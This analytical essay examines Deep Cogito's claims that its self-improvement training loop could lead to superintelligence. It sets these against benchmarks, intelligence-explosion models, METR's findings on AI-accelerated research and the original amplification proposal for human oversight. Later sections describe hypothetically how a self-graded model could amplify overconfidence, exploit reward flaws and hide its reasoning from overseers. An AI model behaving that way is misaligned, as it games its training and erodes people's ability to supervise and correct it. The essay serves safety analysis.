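By the developers' own figures, v2.1 scored higher than R1 0528 in mathematics and lower on the other three tests reported for both models. The gap was widest on SWE-bench, where the testing set-ups may differ. DeepSeek's figures may also be too high. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025)* gives R1 0528 a GPQA score of 76%, which would make the two models about equal on that test. Overall, v2.1 seems roughly level with R1 0528, except perhaps in software repair.

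### Who deserves credit for a DeepSeek base

R1 0528 is an especially useful comparison because it and Cogito's 671B models have the same origin. DeepSeek built R1 on its own V3 base model. The European Open Source AI Index lists V3 as the base of Cogito v2.1 as well. (The Decoder guessed that the base was another DeepSeek model, R1-Lite, because Deep Cogito dates it to November 2024 and V3 came out in December. The index is probably right, since V3 has 671 billion parameters too.)

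The label "best open-weight LLM by a US company" drew criticism because v2.1 is a finetuned DeepSeek model, an objection The Decoder made in its headline. Deep Cogito disclosed the base model but made it less prominent than in its July release, which Willison (2025) lists as cogito-v2-preview-deepseek-671B-MoE. The company dropped DeepSeek from the name of v2.1 and mentioned the base only in a footnote to the launch post.

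Deep Cogito and DeepSeek post-trained the same base model in different ways, and the resulting models performed about equally well. This is the closest thing to a control experiment in the record, though a loose one, because the data and the amount of computation differed. If Deep Cogito's loop had raised the limit on what the base could do, its model should have outperformed DeepSeek's R1. The company could reasonably reply that it had spent too little for that to happen yet.

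Agarwal has a different reply to people who tell him Cogito is "just a fine-tune so it doesn't count". He considers base models a commodity and thinks the value lies in drawing out their unused ability. If he is right, Deep Cogito deserves real credit for v2.1, but the ability came from DeepSeek's base model, so his argument gives no reason to think the loop made the model better than a teacher. A model improved this way might still outdo the people who rate its answers, since a base model learns from more text than any of them could read. But further rounds would help less and less as the unused ability ran out.

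In an example from the July launch post, one of Deep Cogito's models compared photographs of a duck and a lion in a reasoning chain, although the company had used no images in its own training. The company attributed this to transfer from the base model, which could already process images. Training on text had taught the model to reason at length, and it could then reason about images in the same way. The company did not test the model on visual benchmarks.

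Agarwal says Deep Cogito continued to pre-train Llama, feeding the base model more text, before doing any alignment work. Some of the 6.4-point lead over Llama 3.3 on MMLU could therefore come from that text and not from the loop. This is quite plausible for a knowledge test, because the research on self-grading found almost no gain on trivia questions.

Outsiders could test Agarwal's explanation without Deep Cogito's help, since anyone can download both the V3 base model and v2.1. They could give each model hundreds of attempts at the same hard problems, as Yue and colleagues did with other models. If the base model solved everything that v2.1 solved, the training would have drawn out existing ability. Problems that only v2.1 could solve would be the first real sign that the loop had added new ability.

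### Where the models stand in late 2026

By November 2026, Artificial Analysis had no score for v2.1 on the current version of its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, and listed no public service running it. R1 0528's later record gives a rough idea of where v2.1 would stand. Epoch AI ranked R1 0528 seventh of 119 models when it came out, and now ranks it 123rd of 247. It scored 27 on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index, on which the leading open models had reached 52 to 54 by April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

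Deep Cogito can also no longer claim to have the best open model from a US company. SemiAnalysis lists Nemotron 3 Ultra, a newer open model from NVIDIA, at 87.0% on GPQA Diamond and 70.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Cogito v2.1 scored 77.7% and 42.0% on those benchmarks at launch.

Any model from 2025 would look weak by now, so the Cogito models' weakness is little evidence about the method. But if a loop's gains build on one another, its advantage should become clearer over time, and Deep Cogito has released no new model since November 2025 that could be used to check this.

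### The missing rounds

Deep Cogito has not published the most important number, the gain from each round, or even how many rounds any of its models went through. In April 2025 the company planned to release updated versions of all five models after longer training, which would have allowed a before-and-after comparison. Of those five sizes, only the 70B returned in July. In the launch post, the company describes the new 70B as a significant upgrade over Llama but does not state how much it improved on the April model.

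The step from v2 to v2.1 also can't be treated as a round of self-improvement, because a further round would have started from v2. Deep Cogito writes that it built v2.1 from the DeepSeek base model, as it had v2. Each training run may have included several rounds, and v2 may have supplied data for v2.1. But because the two versions seem to share a starting point, the difference between them could come from better data or a revised training recipe as easily as from repeated self-improvement.

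Outsiders can't supply the missing evidence by running the loop themselves. The European Open Source AI Index found no preprint and no information about the hardware, and describes the model card, the document that accompanies the weights, as mainly instructions for use. To check for shrinking gains, researchers would need at least the intermediate versions of one model, saved after each round and tested on the same new questions. Deep Cogito could publish those versions without revealing its training data or code.

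## How the argument compares with the safety literature

If Deep Cogito published those intermediate versions and they showed an equal gain in every round, that would be good evidence for claim (c), that the loop can improve a model without any fixed limit. Most of the AI safety literature on self-improvement is about two other questions, which this evidence would not settle: whether progress would speed up as the models got better, and whether the models would keep doing what people want.

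### What improves what

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for accelerating progress. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Progress would accelerate because each machine would be a better designer than the one that designed it. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

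In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom allowed for the design problem getting harder as AI improves. In his formula, the rate of progress equals the effort applied divided by the problem's resistance. Suppose AI does all the work, so that effort doubles whenever ability doubles. If resistance stays constant, ability grows exponentially. If resistance also doubles whenever ability does, ability rises by the same amount each year. If resistance grows faster than that, progress slows even though the AI keeps getting smarter.

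Arora's loop has some feedback of this kind, because the model takes part in its own amplification. Deep Cogito wrote in April 2025 that as the model improves, "the thinking process itself becomes more powerful." But the model only follows a procedure that people designed. If that procedure works equally well at every level, the model can improve only as fast as the company adds computation. If it works less well on stronger models, as it did in the self-grading experiments, progress levels off.

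This doesn't rule out superintelligence. AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman play without changing its own training code. A self-improvement loop that never accelerates could still reach superintelligence if it didn't stall, but the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, would probably be gradual. Arora's argument therefore assumes less than Good's, because it doesn't require self-improvement to accelerate.

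The loop would become recursive in Good's sense only if the model also improved the procedure, for example by inventing a better way to grade essays. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) sorts kinds of self-improvement by what the system can change. Ordinary training changes only the parameters. A model that trains on its own outputs also changes its training data, and one that grades itself changes the objective as well. In recursive self-improvement, the system can also change its architecture and code, which Weston and Foerster still called a "theoretical vision" in December 2025. Deep Cogito's description fits training on the model's own outputs, perhaps with some self-grading. Nothing in the launch posts suggests that Cogito models designed the company's experiments.

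### When automated research speeds up

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, makes Bostrom's idea measurable. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Eth and Davidson ask whether, if AI could do all the work of AI research, better software alone could make progress accelerate on a fixed stock of chips.

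The answer depends on a number called r. Each doubling of all the research effort so far produces r doublings of software efficiency, meaning how much a given amount of computation can achieve. Write E for that total effort and A for efficiency, so that A is proportional to E^r. Software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E grows at a rate proportional to A. It follows that each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the next three take:

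| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 17 months | 48 months | 136 months |
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 10.9 months | 14.6 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 4.8 months | 4.2 months |
| 3.6 | 3.6 months | 2.2 months | 1.3 months |

Progress therefore accelerates only if r is above 1. Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson found that efficiency had probably grown faster than effort, which puts r above 1. A companion paper by Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) uses a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. As the table shows, that range covers outcomes from an explosion to near-stagnation. Davidson and Houlden thought there was about a 60% chance that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress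 into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

The main objection is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. A million automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would mostly wait for results, and training each new generation of model could take months. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so researchers could run more of them on the same hardware. This reply is reasonable for small experiments, but weaker if the value of many discoveries only becomes clear in very large training runs.

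Davidson (2026) examines that possibility in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Companies have been adding computing power while improving their algorithms, so some algorithms look better than they would on fixed hardware, which inflates r. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably compare new algorithms with ones from only a few months earlier. In his invented example, new algorithms seem to make training about 3.3 times as efficient, but the gain is only 2.5 times if computing power stays the same. A correction of that size would cut the measured growth rate by about a quarter and lower an r of 1.2 to about 0.9, so even a small bias matters when the central estimate is this close to the threshold.

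Arora has published nothing comparable to r, which measures the return on research. He and the company have also not publicly forecast how quickly superintelligence would follow once the loop worked. The missing round-by-round results would help, but they would show only the return on training computation.

### What forecasters rely on in late 2026

Forecasters have recently become much more confident that AI will accelerate its own development, but their evidence comes from whole laboratories. The most influential evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about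 twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

The estimate is very uncertain. Different analyses of the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other laboratories' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

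The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, still changed its forecast sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They describe the METR study as the biggest reason for the change.

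In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion from the same study. He now thinks that better AI adds much more research labour than he had expected. But the study barely changed his view of how much progress that labour can produce without more computing power for experiments, and he writes that an intelligence explosion "could still go either way".

Another explanation bears more directly on Arora's argument. The pseudonymous forum user nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running thread that began in 2024), points out that OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models changed pace in late 2025. Perhaps both companies got the same one-off benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, with Anthropic getting it later. If so, the cause was a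 training method quite similar to Arora's loop, rather than AI doing research. That would be an encouraging sign of how much such training can add. But progress at each company changed pace once and then stayed roughly steady, whereas an accelerating loop would make it keep speeding up.

METR's other November analysis concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text. OpenAI had published this loss for 13 of its models, measured on its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. The forum user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that two years of delayed human research took effect all at once, and considers this the default explanation.

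Whatever the cause, these figures can't be evidence for Arora's loop. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. Deep Cogito's method belongs almost entirely to that later stage. Faster progress in pretraining would give the company better base models to start from, but the laboratories that trained those models would deserve the credit.

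### What IDA was for

Deep Cogito took the name of its method from a proposal for keeping AI under control. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train AI for tasks too complicated for a person to judge, such as designing a public transport system. Developers could instead train on something easier to measure, such as user satisfaction, but a capable system might learn to manipulate its users into giving high ratings.

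Their solution is to give the human judge help. Suppose someone has to compare two transport plans. She asks one copy of the model which plan serves more people, another what each would cost, and another what could go wrong, then weighs the answers and decides. This is the amplification step, since she and the copies together can do better than a single copy. The model then learns, through training, to give the group's answer. In the next round, she has better assistants and can take on harder questions.

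At first the model answers at random and the human does all the work. Later she mostly coordinates, but Christiano and colleagues write that she "must be involved" because "there is no external objective to guide learning". For example, choosing between a cheap network that neglects one district and an expensive one that serves everybody is a value judgement, which the model learns to make from how she combines the answers. Christiano and colleagues hope that the model's ability can grow far beyond hers while its aims stay close to hers.

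Christiano and colleagues hoped for this but had not shown it. Their experiments used five small computational tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. They acknowledged that the experiments did not test whether people can break real problems into suitable parts. They also planned to train a second model to imitate the human's decisions, because asking a person every time would be too slow. So even in the original version, a person would take part directly in only a small fraction of the training.

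Deep Cogito keeps the name and calls the method an "alignment strategy", but the amplification step it describes is only more computation by the model, with no mention of a person. In this respect the method is closer to AlphaGo Zero, where the rules of Go define winning and nobody's values matter. Christiano and colleagues say the main difference between their method and the game-playing programs is that theirs had no outside objective, so a human had to supply one.

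The word "overseer" covers both supplying ability, by showing the model how to do something, and supplying aims, by deciding what counts as a good result. Arora's argument is about ability, and he is right that a model shouldn't have to stop improving where its teacher's ability ends. Christiano's method was also meant to get past that limit, but it kept the human to supply the aims. If no human takes part, whatever selects the better answers supplies the aims instead. That is harmless for a mathematical proof, but when the model advises a patient or a government, the grader's standard for a good answer becomes the model's.

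### How a flaw could grow

The calculation used earlier for right and wrong answers also applies to unwanted behaviour. Suppose 5% of a model's answers sound more certain than the evidence allows, and the grader accepts 90% of these overconfident answers and 60% of the rest. Each round then multiplies the odds of overconfidence by 1.5. About 29% of the answers are overconfident after five rounds, and 75% are after ten. No single round changes the model very much, and benchmark scores might rise the whole time.

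If the model grades itself, the bias could also grow from round to round, because each new grader comes from training that rewarded that bias. Weston and Foerster list related problems for models that train on their own outputs, which may learn to exploit flaws in their reward or drift away from human reasoning. They add that when models grade themselves, it is hard to know whether the judgements are reliable and match human values.

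Distillation can make these flaws harder to find, because a model that directly predicts the result of its reasoning leaves less reasoning for people to read. The original IDA has this weakness too. Christiano and colleagues expected the trained model to discard the human's step-by-step method and perhaps solve the problem in a completely different way.

These are risks of the method as described, and nobody has shown that they have occurred in a Cogito model. Deep Cogito paid for some human data, so people may have supplied part of the judgement that the description leaves out. The company has not explained how it would get the reliable supervision it says it needs, or whether it checks for unwanted behaviour between rounds. The evaluations in its first two launch posts measure the models' capabilities and do not test whether their aims have shifted. This is a serious problem for a plan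 to build superintelligence, though a small one for models that other developers have long since overtaken.

Leading developers and forecasters treat the same gap as a reason for caution. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that uncertainty about alignment means "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Lifland and colleagues do not expect anyone to know how to align a superhuman AI researcher by 2027, so they want companies to pause or slow down. An AI researcher with the wrong aims could pass them on to every system it builds.

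### Keeping researchers involved

Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta, propose building AI specifically to do research with people, which they call co-improvement. Humans and AI would work together to choose problems, design experiments and find out why a method failed, and developers would train and test models on how well they collaborate. They argue that this would be safer, because people could steer at every stage, and faster, because humans and AI are currently good at different things.

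The argument about speed holds only for a limited time. The METR study suggests that AI and human researchers already make faster progress together, but Weston and Foerster expect AI to surpass people in more and more respects. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, human participation will soon slow research down, and companies will be under pressure to drop it. The case for co-improvement would then have to rest on safety alone. Weston and Foerster offer no experiments on whether co-improvement is safer, and they expect its success to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself, so they disagree with Arora more about how to reach superintelligence than about the outcome.

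The two approaches can also be combined, because co-improvement is about who does the research and Arora's loop is a training procedure that researchers can run, inspect and change. Deep Cogito's staff decide what to try next, so humans are involved in its wider research process even if they are not involved in the amplification step. How much this adds to safety depends on whether the staff look for changes in the model's aims between rounds and stop when they find one.

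### Openness as a safeguard

According to his investor Agarwal, Arora responds to the weakness of human oversight by arguing that the most advanced models should be open to inspection. Open weights do help, because outsiders can test a model without the developer's permission, study its internal workings and publish results that the developer might prefer to keep quiet. With a closed model, outsiders depend on the access the company allows, and the redactions in the METR study show how much that can leave out.

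The argument for openness partly conflicts with the worry behind it. If nobody can tell how a model smarter than its supervisors will behave in new situations, giving more people the weights doesn't solve the problem, though it does increase the chance that somebody will invent a method that works. Outsiders looking for such a method would also benefit from the training data and the intermediate versions, which would let them find the round in which a flaw appeared. Weston and Foerster defend openness on similar grounds, as reproducible science that others can check and build on.

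The stronger objection is that releasing open weights is permanent. A developer can withdraw a flawed model that runs only on its own servers, but old copies of open weights remain in use. A self-improvement loop makes this worse, because anyone with enough computing power could run further rounds from the released model without supervision. Deep Cogito itself starts from other companies' released models.

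Closed weights aren't complete protection either. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the weights. Still, theft is less certain than a release the developer has promised.

Weston and Foerster favour "managed openness", with limits where the potential harm requires them, and warn companies not to use safety as an excuse for protecting their commercial interests. The benefits of inspection easily outweigh the added risk for a model like Cogito v2.1, which is no more capable than others that anyone can download. If a model were well beyond human ability, outside testers would need access while the developer could still cancel the release. Deep Cogito has promised to open every model it creates, without making outside testing a condition.
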